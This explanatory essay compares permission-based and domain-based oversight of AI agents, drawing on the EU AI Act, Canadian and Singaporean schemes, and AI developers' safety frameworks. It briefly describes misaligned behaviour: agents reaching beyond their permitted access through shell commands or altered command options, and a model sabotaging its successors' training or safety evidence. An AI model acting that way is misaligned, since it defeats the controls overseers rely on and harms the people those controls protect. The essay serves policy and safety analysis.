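# Should oversight of AI agents scale with their action permissions rather than their domain?

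## Two ways to decide how closely an AI agent is watched

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and using software tools, often over many steps. If a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent can look up the order, email the courier and send a replacement. Because agents act, someone has to decide how much oversight each one gets. Oversight means the checks that people or institutions place on an agent, including approval before it acts, monitoring, later audits, and legal duties on the companies that build and use it.

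Most AI law uses domain-based classification, which sets duties by the field in which a system works, such as recruitment, credit or policing. A rival approach bases oversight on what the agent may do, how far it acts without a person approving each step, and whether anyone can undo the result. The two approaches can lead to opposite results. A program that ranks job applicants gets close scrutiny under the first even if it can't change any files, while the second focuses on any program that has the password to a company's live database, whatever business the company is in.

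### How an agent acts, and where a limit can hold

The language model inside an agent can only request actions, which other software then carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. If a customer complains to a shop's agent about a broken kettle, for example, the model can output a structured request that names a refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then requests another tool or writes its final answer. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, but the model still only produces the request.

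That gap between request and execution is where a limit can hold, and operators have several places to put one.

The outermost layer of permissions is the credential, the password, key or token that lets the agent into another system. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for issuing credentials task by task, because an agent can't misuse a credential it was never issued, however capable it becomes. This holds only if the agent can't find a spare copy in a forgotten file. Credentials also tend to be coarse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. If the user signs in with a "classic" access token that covers repositories (project folders), the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

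Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write three kinds of access rules. Allow rules let a tool run without approval, ask rules make the program stop and prompt the user, and deny rules block the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition. Because the program enforces these rules, an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that telling a model not to delete files is a suggestion it may or may not follow, not a security control.

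An approval prompt shows the user a command and lets them decide whether it runs. They can answer yes, no, or "yes, and don't ask again." For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the third answer saves a rule that lets it run without a prompt in later sessions in the same project. The agent program may also use a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to the University of Vermont's IT guide to Claude Code, the program checks its rules before a tool runs, while the sandbox restricts a shell command and everything it starts, regardless of what the command does.

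Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce any such system to two questions: what can the agent access, and when must it ask for approval? It helps to separate them because people often use "permissions" for both.

### Four agents

Four invented but ordinary agents will serve as test cases throughout. All closely resemble examples in Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of commercial uses.

A hospital runs a records summariser that reads patients' files and shows the doctor a one-page summary. It can't write to the files or send anything out. A software company runs a coding agent with production credentials, which give it access to the live systems that customers use. An employer runs a CV-ranking agent that reads applications and returns an ordered list. It changes nothing itself, and a recruiter decides whom to call. A retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads orders, answers messages and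 can issue refunds.

An agent's domain, such as medicine, software, hiring or retail, is the easier property to state. Its action permissions are the actions the operator has authorised it to take and the resources it may take them on. For the refund agent, that might be "refund up to $100 on an order from the last 60 days".

Effective access is everything an agent can reach, including through credentials nobody meant to give it, and it can be far wider than the permissions the agent was formally given. Claude Code's documentation gives two examples. A user can restrict the web-fetching tool to a single site, but if the agent may also run shell commands, it can still reach any web address. A rule against the command "git push", which uploads code, doesn't apply to the same command with an extra option in the middle. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds two routes that no list of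 an agent's own permissions would include. An agent without access to a sensitive file may have authority to approve somebody else's access to it, or may influence a second agent that has access.

Autonomy level means how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Scales for this go back decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The scale that comes up most often for AI agents is the work of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name five levels after the role left to the user. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in only at blockers or risky steps, and an observer merely watches. (Anyone who meets a "level 3" agent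 should check which scale is in use. In one that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI.)

Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects, and what doing so would take. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) insist that it depends on the action, not on who approves it. A payment is equally hard to recover whether or not a manager approved it. They place drafts and pending records on one level of their scale, and payments and final submissions on the level above. A designer can move an action down a level by having the agent write a provisional record that a separate step makes final.

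| Agent | Domain | What it may do | Autonomy | Undoing a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records summariser | Medicine | Read files, display a summary | Runs unprompted whenever a doctor opens a file | The record is untouched; a wrong treatment may be permanent |
| Coding agent | Software | Read and write code, run commands on live systems | Works for long stretches alone | Easy for code; for deleted data, only with a backup |
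| CV-ranking agent | Hiring | Read applications, return a list | Ranks the whole pile alone; a recruiter decides | The list takes seconds to redo; a lost job may never come back |
| Refund agent | Retail | Read orders, send messages, refund money | Alone below a limit, with staff approval above it | Possible, at a cost that may exceed the refund |

Each property can change while the others stay the same. The summariser and the CV-ranking agent have nearly the same permissions but work in different domains. Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five autonomy levels, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. They also describe an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, and another that has many tools but repeatedly stops for feedback. In a commercial example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes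 a feature that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchases over time. If that happens, the agents' autonomy level will rise while their permission to buy stays the same.

Safin and Balta would object to treating reach and autonomy as fully independent. Although a designer can set them separately, they argue, the choice of one should depend on the other, because an agent that runs alone gives people fewer chances to catch its errors and so needs a narrower reach to be reliable. They think an agent that only reads can run with almost no supervision, since it can't alter any official record and the risk of a consequential wrong action is small. The CV-ranking agent is a hard case for this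 reasoning, because it alters no record either, yet a person's job may depend on its output. The last column of the table raises the same problem, since the two read-only agents' own acts are trivial to undo, but what a doctor or recruiter does next may not be.

### Running supervision and legal classification

"How closely should this agent be watched?" covers two decisions that different people make at different times.

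One decision is how an organisation supervises an agent while it runs. It often applies to a single action, and the organisation can change it the same day. Nannini and colleagues distinguish review after the fact, real-time monitoring with the power to intervene, and continuous monitoring of the system as a whole. They conclude that review after the fact isn't enough where an action is irreversible and a mistake would leave an unacceptable risk, and that someone must be able to step in before such an action takes effect. Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of intervention. A checkpoint halts the work at a fixed point every time, however good the output looks. An escalation happens only when the agent's own assessment triggers it, for instance when it has low confidence in an answer. Escalation saves labour but relies on the agent to detect problems. *TrustX* uses the autonomy levels of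 Feng and colleagues to decide how strict an organisation's internal controls should be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse, and apply stricter checks to everything else.

The other decision is which systems should carry legal duties such as documentation, testing before sale, registration and liability. A legislature makes this decision in advance, for thousands of products it has never seen, so it needs a criterion that a company can apply before launch and a regulator can check. An agent's maker can usually state its intended field of use at that point, but its effective access may depend on a token that a customer adds a year later.

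Deciding which agents carry legal duties is separate from deciding how closely to supervise them, and the two decisions can rest on different criteria. The EU AI Act, as Nannini and colleagues read it, assigns its main duties by domain but bases the human oversight it then requires on the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. A regulator could do the reverse by licensing any agent that can move money and letting firms supervise it in whatever way suits their trade. Much of the argument between the two approaches confuses these decisions. If an experiment found that approval prompts stop coding agents from wiping databases, a software company would have a good reason to switch the prompts on, but the finding wouldn't help decide whether the maker of a CV-ranking agent should owe anything to the applicants.

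### Agents with no fixed field

General-purpose agents make the choice more urgent. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, down from $100. They browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* offers them for catching a rise in an internet bill, requesting a refund on a television once the user approves, hunting for apartments, rearranging volunteers' shifts and finding leads for a small business. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* adds arranging travel and debugging computer systems.

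No field of use fits that list. If the owner of the small business asks the same assistant to sort a stack of job applications, it is being used in hiring, though its permissions haven't changed. The same release brought Dots to the European Economic Area, where the law regulates AI largely by field of use. Nannini and colleagues write that companies selling such platforms can either rule out sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or build for the most demanding legal tier they can foresee. A company that does neither risks heavy legal duties because of what a customer chose to do.

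Permissions are also hard to base oversight on, because they differ from one user to the next and can change overnight. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch page. Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026) that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. A list of tools is almost uninformative for such an agent, because "send email" covers both a lunch invitation and a letter of resignation. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes that permissions describe effects within a task rather than access to an interface, so that an operator would authorise "rebook this flight for under $300" instead of "use the browser". OpenAI offers users custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy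 into dots* (2026), but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found fine-grained permission control still uncommon across agent software generally.

### What evidence would count

If permissions are the better guide, serious harm should be concentrated among agents with wide effective access and hard-to-undo actions, both within each field and across fields. The comparison within a field matters because permissions and field may be correlated. If hospitals rarely let software write to anything while start-ups give it production keys, someone using a raw count of accidents could attribute to permissions a difference that comes from the field, or the reverse. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by using a matched control, a copy of the experiment that differs only in the factor under test. For example, they can run the same agent on the same task with and without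 the power to delete.

The case for domain-based oversight is stronger if systems that could only read, score or advise have seriously harmed people. It is also stronger if the same permission does slight damage in one field and grave damage in another. For example, stopping a recurring payment is a nuisance if it covers a film subscription but may lead to eviction if it is a housing benefit, even though a log of tool calls would show the same action in both cases.

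Harm that someone actually suffered should weigh more than a weakness that researchers exposed in a test, although tests may provide most of the evidence for new kinds of agent. Incident counts should also be judged against how widely the agents are used. Twenty wiped databases in a year would be alarming if a few hundred companies ran coding agents with production credentials, but much less so if a million did.

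In practice, supervision also depends on whether the people who are supposed to approve risky actions really look at them. In law, effective access could predict harm very well and still be a poor category if neither the company nor the regulator can establish what a given agent can reach.

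## What laws and official guidance sort AI systems by

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed attempt so far to settle in advance which AI systems deserve heavy legal duties. It has several tiers. The top tier is banned outright, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Most software is in the bottom tier, where the Act requires little or nothing. The main duties apply to the high-risk systems in between, and include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, but some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

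### The high-risk test

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes into the high-risk category. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if EU safety law requires an outside body to check a product before sale and the system is that product or one of its safety components. Annex I lists the safety laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

The other route depends on use. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is listed, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. For instance, a program that tracks an employer's reputation on social media relates to recruitment,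 but it falls outside the list because it doesn't select anyone.

Whether a system has a listed use depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before launch, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

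According to the European Commission, this part of the test depends only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use, regardless of how autonomous the system is or whether a human is involved. A tool that rejects the bottom half of a pile of applications by itself starts in the same class as one that sends every suggestion to a recruiter. The Commission reasons that a human reviewer doesn't change what a system is for. It also treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider can't add a reviewer and call the system low-risk.

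Article 6(3) then lets some systems back out. A provider may exempt a system that has a listed use if the system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed file.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
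- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

All four rest on the idea that the system has no material influence on a decision. The Commission reads them narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" isn't, because the label affects what the official goes on to read. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of someone's data to evaluate personal aspects, such as their reliability or performance at work.

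The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before launch and enter the exempt system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the written reasons, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

### Where the four agents fall

The CV-ranking agent is high-risk because Annex III lists systems for recruitment and selection, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives the example of a nearly identical tool that scores applicants and produces a "top 5" list. Recruiters can override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The exemptions don't apply, since ranking people by suitability is a value judgement and will usually be profiling as well.

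The Commission would exempt some hiring tools that act on the outside world. One connects to the company's calendars to schedule interviews, proposes times and sends reminders to candidates. Another emails applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived. The CV-ranking agent never acts on the outside world, but unlike these tools, it affects who gets the job. So the agent with the fewest action permissions in an employer's recruitment department can be subject to the heaviest legal duties.

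A coding agent with production credentials is normally not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III has no entry for software development or for running IT systems in general, so a company can give such an agent the power to delete all its customers' data without making it high-risk. The closest entry covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including cloud services and data centres, but the Commission reads it narrowly. The component must directly protect against physical harm to people or property, and a member state must have formally identified the operator as critical. A fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that optimise the network, predict its load, manage trouble tickets or serve only cybersecurity do not. An agent that maintains the centre's software presumably wouldn't qualify either.

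The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, may provide a narrow basis for classifying some coding agents as high-risk. It amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its revised definition of a safety component has two parts. The first covers components that have a safety function, and the explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance. The second covers components whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. If a coding agent maintained the control software of a waterworks, a lawyer could argue that it falls under the second part. But under Annex III, the provider must still have intended the system as a safety component, so the argument would be hard to win for an ordinary coding tool.

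The refund agent isn't high-risk either, because retail refunds aren't on the list. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to it, as it does to any AI system, and the transparency rules for systems that interact with people have applied since August 2026. If a public authority used the same software to decide who qualifies for an essential benefit, the software would normally become high-risk, even though its power to pay or refuse to pay would be much the same.

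The records summariser is the hardest of the four to classify. Ordinary hospital care isn't one of the eight areas, so the agent can usually become high-risk only by the product route. If the provider intends the summaries to guide diagnosis or treatment, the software may be a medical device, and devices above the lowest risk class generally need an outside check. If the provider intends it only to find and display documents, it probably isn't a device. Two hospitals could therefore run programs with the same read-only access to the same kind of files, but only one program would be high-risk.

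### Linked actions and open-ended assistants

Agents often work in groups, and a provider could try to split a high-risk task into pieces that each look harmless. Suppose one agent converts CVs to a standard format, a second looks up each applicant's qualifications, and a third writes notes on who seems to fit the job. The European Commission would assess the three as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same approach to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part can keep its exemption if it is separable and contributes nothing to the decision about the person.

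Under this rule, the chain of actions matters only for determining its purpose. A long series of tool calls that wipes a database has no listed purpose, so the rule does not cover it, however much damage it does.

The drafting is also inconsistent. A later paragraph omits the proviso about a high-risk purpose and denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". On its own, that paragraph would make the interview scheduler high-risk as soon as a company connected it to a larger agent that also booked meeting rooms. The Commission probably intends the narrower wording, since it fits the rest of the text.

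The provider of an assistant with no fixed field, such as Dots, can't exclude hiring from the assistant's intended purpose just by never mentioning it. If a provider presents a system as useful across many contexts and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers openly promote their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

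Here the high-risk test comes closest to depending on what a system can do, but the provider still controls the outcome through its documents. A company selling a general-purpose office agent that can write code, among other tasks, could take it out of the high-risk category by rewriting the brochure, manual and contract to clearly exclude the listed uses, without removing any of the agent's credentials.

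Customers can also move a system into the high-risk category. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a document summariser that a company connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. It advises teams to review the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. This is sensible because a new tool is often the first sign of a new purpose. In law, though, the summariser's classification changes because it now ranks applicants. If it gained access to the hiring records but went on summarising office policies, its classification would stay the same.

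All of this comes from a draft the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably start from them. According to a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

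### Autonomy and reversibility inside the Act

The Act does take autonomy and reversibility into account in Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III without a full new law. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider, among other criteria, how far a system acts autonomously, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm, how dependent those people are on the outcome, and how easily someone can correct or reverse that outcome.

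Under the reversibility criterion, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. The employer can redo the CV-ranking agent's list in seconds, but if the list discriminated against someone, the outcome doesn't legally count as easy to undo. A coding agent's deletion might count as reversible if the company has a good backup and nobody's health or rights suffered in the meantime. The criterion therefore concerns what happened to people, whereas engineers usually call an action reversible if the computer system can return to its earlier state.

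Article 7 also requires any new use to fall within one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could perhaps add some coding agents under critical infrastructure, but it couldn't add coding agents in general, even highly autonomous ones that could do permanent damage. That would need a new area, which only the EU's legislature can create. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider the nature and amount of data a system processes, but no separate criterion covers its action permissions, meaning what it can change.

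Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk, because it helps determine how much human oversight Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements are harder to meet for an agent that acts than for software that gives advice, such as a ranking that a recruiter can ignore. If a hiring agent has already sent 400 rejection emails, it is too late to stop it or usefully reverse what it did, so the provider would have to build in a pause before sending.

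The Act mentions tools in its separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build into their products. The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate such a model as posing systemic risk, which brings duties to evaluate it and manage its risks. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. More tools can therefore mean more duties under EU law, but those duties fall on the company that provides the model. A software firm that gives an agent built on that model the password to its live database gets no new duty from Annex XIII.

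### The delayed start

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because national authorities and the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply weren't ready. The bodies that write the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

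Systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This relief covers a whole type and model of system if the provider lawfully sold one unit before the duties began.

A significant change of design is probably easier to picture for a scanner than for an agent. Suppose a company launches a hiring agent in mid-2027 that can only rank applications, and in 2028 the agent gains the ability to reject people and close their files. That could be a significant change of design or merely a new setting. The amended Act doesn't mention new tools in this provision, and how such changes are classified may decide whether some agents stay outside the rules for years.

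### Whether the Act fits agents

Some of the criticism concerns how the Act defines an AI system. *Agents and the EU Act*, an article by the security company Netskope, reports that one lawmaker worried the definition seems to focus on systems that produce outputs, whereas agents take actions. The lawmaker later heard at a hearing that the Act does cover agents. Netskope accepts that agents are AI systems but objects that the Commission still hadn't said whether an action is an output.

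This objection is weaker than it sounds, because every tool call begins as an output of the model. The Act's definition also refers to outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", which fairly describes a command that deletes a file.

The European Commission says the EU AI Act doesn't need a separate category for AI agents. It notes that people use the term for many different things, and says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, similarly explains that the Act puts requirements on both the underlying models and the agents built on them. Nannini and colleagues add that providers of agents also face the EU's data protection, cybersecurity and product liability laws. A coding agent that isn't high-risk under the Act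 can therefore still get its maker or user into legal trouble.

These replies show that the Act applies to agents, but they don't settle the more serious complaint, that it puts the heavy duties on the wrong ones. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight needs to shift fundamentally because agents can plan and carry out tasks across separate external systems. They would move it towards the orchestration layer, where several agents interact and, in their view, new risks of misalignment arise. The high-risk test is hard to apply to that layer because software that passes work between agents often has no purpose of its own and takes on the purposes of whichever agents are connected at the time.

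Customers also often connect tools after the provider has classified the product. If an agent started outside the high-risk category, giving it wider credentials does not by itself require a new classification. The *Digital Omnibus* did not change this. It names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. The code describes which technologies an inspector is competent to assess and does not affect which agents need inspecting.

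A defender of the Act could argue that the gap is deliberate, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company already has strong reasons to avoid losing its own database without help from a regulator. This argument is persuasive when the damage stays inside the company, but much less so when the database holds other people's wages or hospital appointments, since those people never chose the agent and can't check its credentials. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office has put out a tender that includes work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

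### Official schemes with other sorting keys

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorts systems by the impact of the decisions they are used for. It applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Before launching a system, the department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are typically reversible and brief. Level II effects are moderate, likely reversible and short-term. Level III effects are difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual.

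Reversibility and duration here refer to the decision's effects on the life of the person who receives it. If a department wrongly refuses a work permit, an official can correct the record in a minute, but the job may have gone to someone else. The impact level then helps determine how much autonomy the department may allow. At Levels I and II the software can decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. This is the reverse of a scheme that starts from an agent's autonomy and works out the risk. The department must also update its assessment when the system's functions or scope change, so a new tool can prompt a reassessment. But a coding agent that maintains the department's servers gets no impact level, because it makes no administrative decision about anyone.

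In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a framework for software that is a medical device in its own right. The framework sorts this software by the patient's condition and by what people use the software's output for. They may use it to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management by guiding the next step in care, or only to inform clinical management. Together, the two properties determine the software's category, and Category IV has the highest impact.

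| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Suppose the records summariser counts as a device. If it only collects relevant facts about patients with mild conditions, it belongs in Category I. If its summary gives the diagnosis on which a doctor will immediately treat a suspected stroke, it belongs in Category IV. The agent has the same permissions in both cases, to read files and display text. The matrix sorts systems by domain, but much more finely than a rule that treats all of medicine alike, and it separates systems that can make the same tool calls.

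Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 medical-device regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in the highest class if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. As in Canada, the classification depends on what may happen to a person because of the software's action, rather than on the action itself.

Singapore comes much closer to sorting by permissions. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends that organisations assess an agent's risk before deploying it. The risk factors include access to sensitive data and external systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, whether its actions are reversible, how autonomous it is and how complex the task is. The field of use is also a factor, because some fields tolerate errors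 better than others. The framework then recommends limiting the agent's tools and autonomy, and placing human checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments.

On these factors, the coding agent would get the most attention of the four. The CV-ranking agent would look low-risk on write access but riskier on sensitive data and field of use, so it would still get some scrutiny under the Singaporean approach. The framework has no formula for combining the factors, so two careful companies could rate the same agent differently.

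National cybersecurity agencies put even more weight on access. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat excessive privileges as one of the main risks of agents. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, avoid broad or unrestricted access, and follow least privilege, the security rule that a program or user gets only the access its task needs. Until security practice for agents matures, they recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies deal with intrusions and outages, and unsurprisingly they write much more about stolen credentials than about unfair shortlists.

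| Scheme | What triggers a duty | Who must assess it | Does a new tool change the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a regulated product that needs an outside check | The provider, under the eye of national authorities | Only if it changes the intended purpose or the system's role in the product |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A model's capabilities and reach | The provider and the Commission | Possibly, since tool use is a criterion for designation |
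| Canada's directive | An administrative decision by a federal department | The department | It must reassess if functions or scope change; the level may stay the same |
| Medical software matrix | The patient's condition and the use of the output, once national law adopts the categories | The manufacturer, with regulators or inspectors for higher classes | Only if it changes the use of the output or the patients concerned |
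| Singapore's framework | No binding trigger; risk depends on access, reversibility, autonomy and field | The organisation that deploys the agent | Yes |
| Cybersecurity agencies' guidance | No binding trigger; controls depend largely on access and privileges | The organisation that deploys the agent | Yes |

The two schemes that respond most directly when an agent gains a new tool are both voluntary, and both are written for the organisation that runs the agent. That organisation can check which accounts it has connected, but a provider in another country often can't, and under the EU Act the provider does most of the classifying. A legislature that wanted binding duties based on permissions would therefore have to place many of them on deployers, including small firms that have never classified a product, or make providers restrict what their customers can connect.

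## What AI companies' safety frameworks sort by

The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. These rules depend mostly on what the underlying model can do, especially in biology, cyberattack and AI research, rather than on its field of use or its permissions. The level of ability at which a company says more safeguards are needed is called a capability threshold. Twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, have published such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the elements these policies share.

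A threshold applies to a model, whatever product someone later builds on it. A model that could coach a beginner through making a known biological weapon would cross the threshold even if its maker sold it for writing poems and gave it no tools. Classification under the EU AI Act mostly starts from what the provider says a system is for, while a permissions-based scheme would start from what a particular customer has connected to it.

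| System | By field of use, under the EU's high-risk test | By permissions | By capability thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV-ranking agent | Heavy duties | Light oversight, since it changes nothing | Depends on the model underneath |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Normally no heavy duties | Close oversight | Depends on the model underneath |
| Chatbot without tools that could coach a weapon-maker | No heavy duties unless it has a listed use | Light oversight | Strong safeguards |

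The CV-ranking agent and the coding agent could run on the same model. If they did, a capability threshold couldn't tell them apart.

### What triggers stronger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat, while a Critical model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also while developing a Critical one.

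OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore uses reversibility to choose which catastrophes to prepare for, not to decide which tool calls need approval.

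OpenAI's safety testing takes tools into account. It tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model, so it uses the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. Its biological tests cover whether the model can work with relevant tools, for example to order materials online. But these are tools a determined attacker might supply, and they may have little in common with the tools a given customer has connected.

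In OpenAI's framework, restricting permissions is mainly a safeguard. If a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, OpenAI can argue that its restricted permissions prevent it from doing serious harm. The framework also covers new agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and major new features that make an earlier safety assessment out of date. Neither provision applies when a customer gives an existing agent another password.

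OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability finding can lead to limits on access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, moved tests into isolated environments, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

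OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Even a capability rating therefore depends on an assumption about access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to using access as a trigger. Of the four thresholds it lists under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that could automate the work of top research teams. The remaining one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceive. If such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a global catastrophe, Anthropic thinks their developer should have to make a strong argument that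 they won't.

That one test combines access, autonomy and reversibility, but it applies to few systems. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and perhaps later in governments. It recommends familiar security measures there: dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can do, reviewing their code and monitoring them. Autonomy also affects what the company must publish, because its regular risk reports must cover any unreleased model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

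Under this policy, a model could need a much stronger safety argument when Anthropic uses it to write the company's own training code than when a retailer uses it to issue refunds. The coding agent with production credentials also has access to sensitive assets, but wiping a customer database would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

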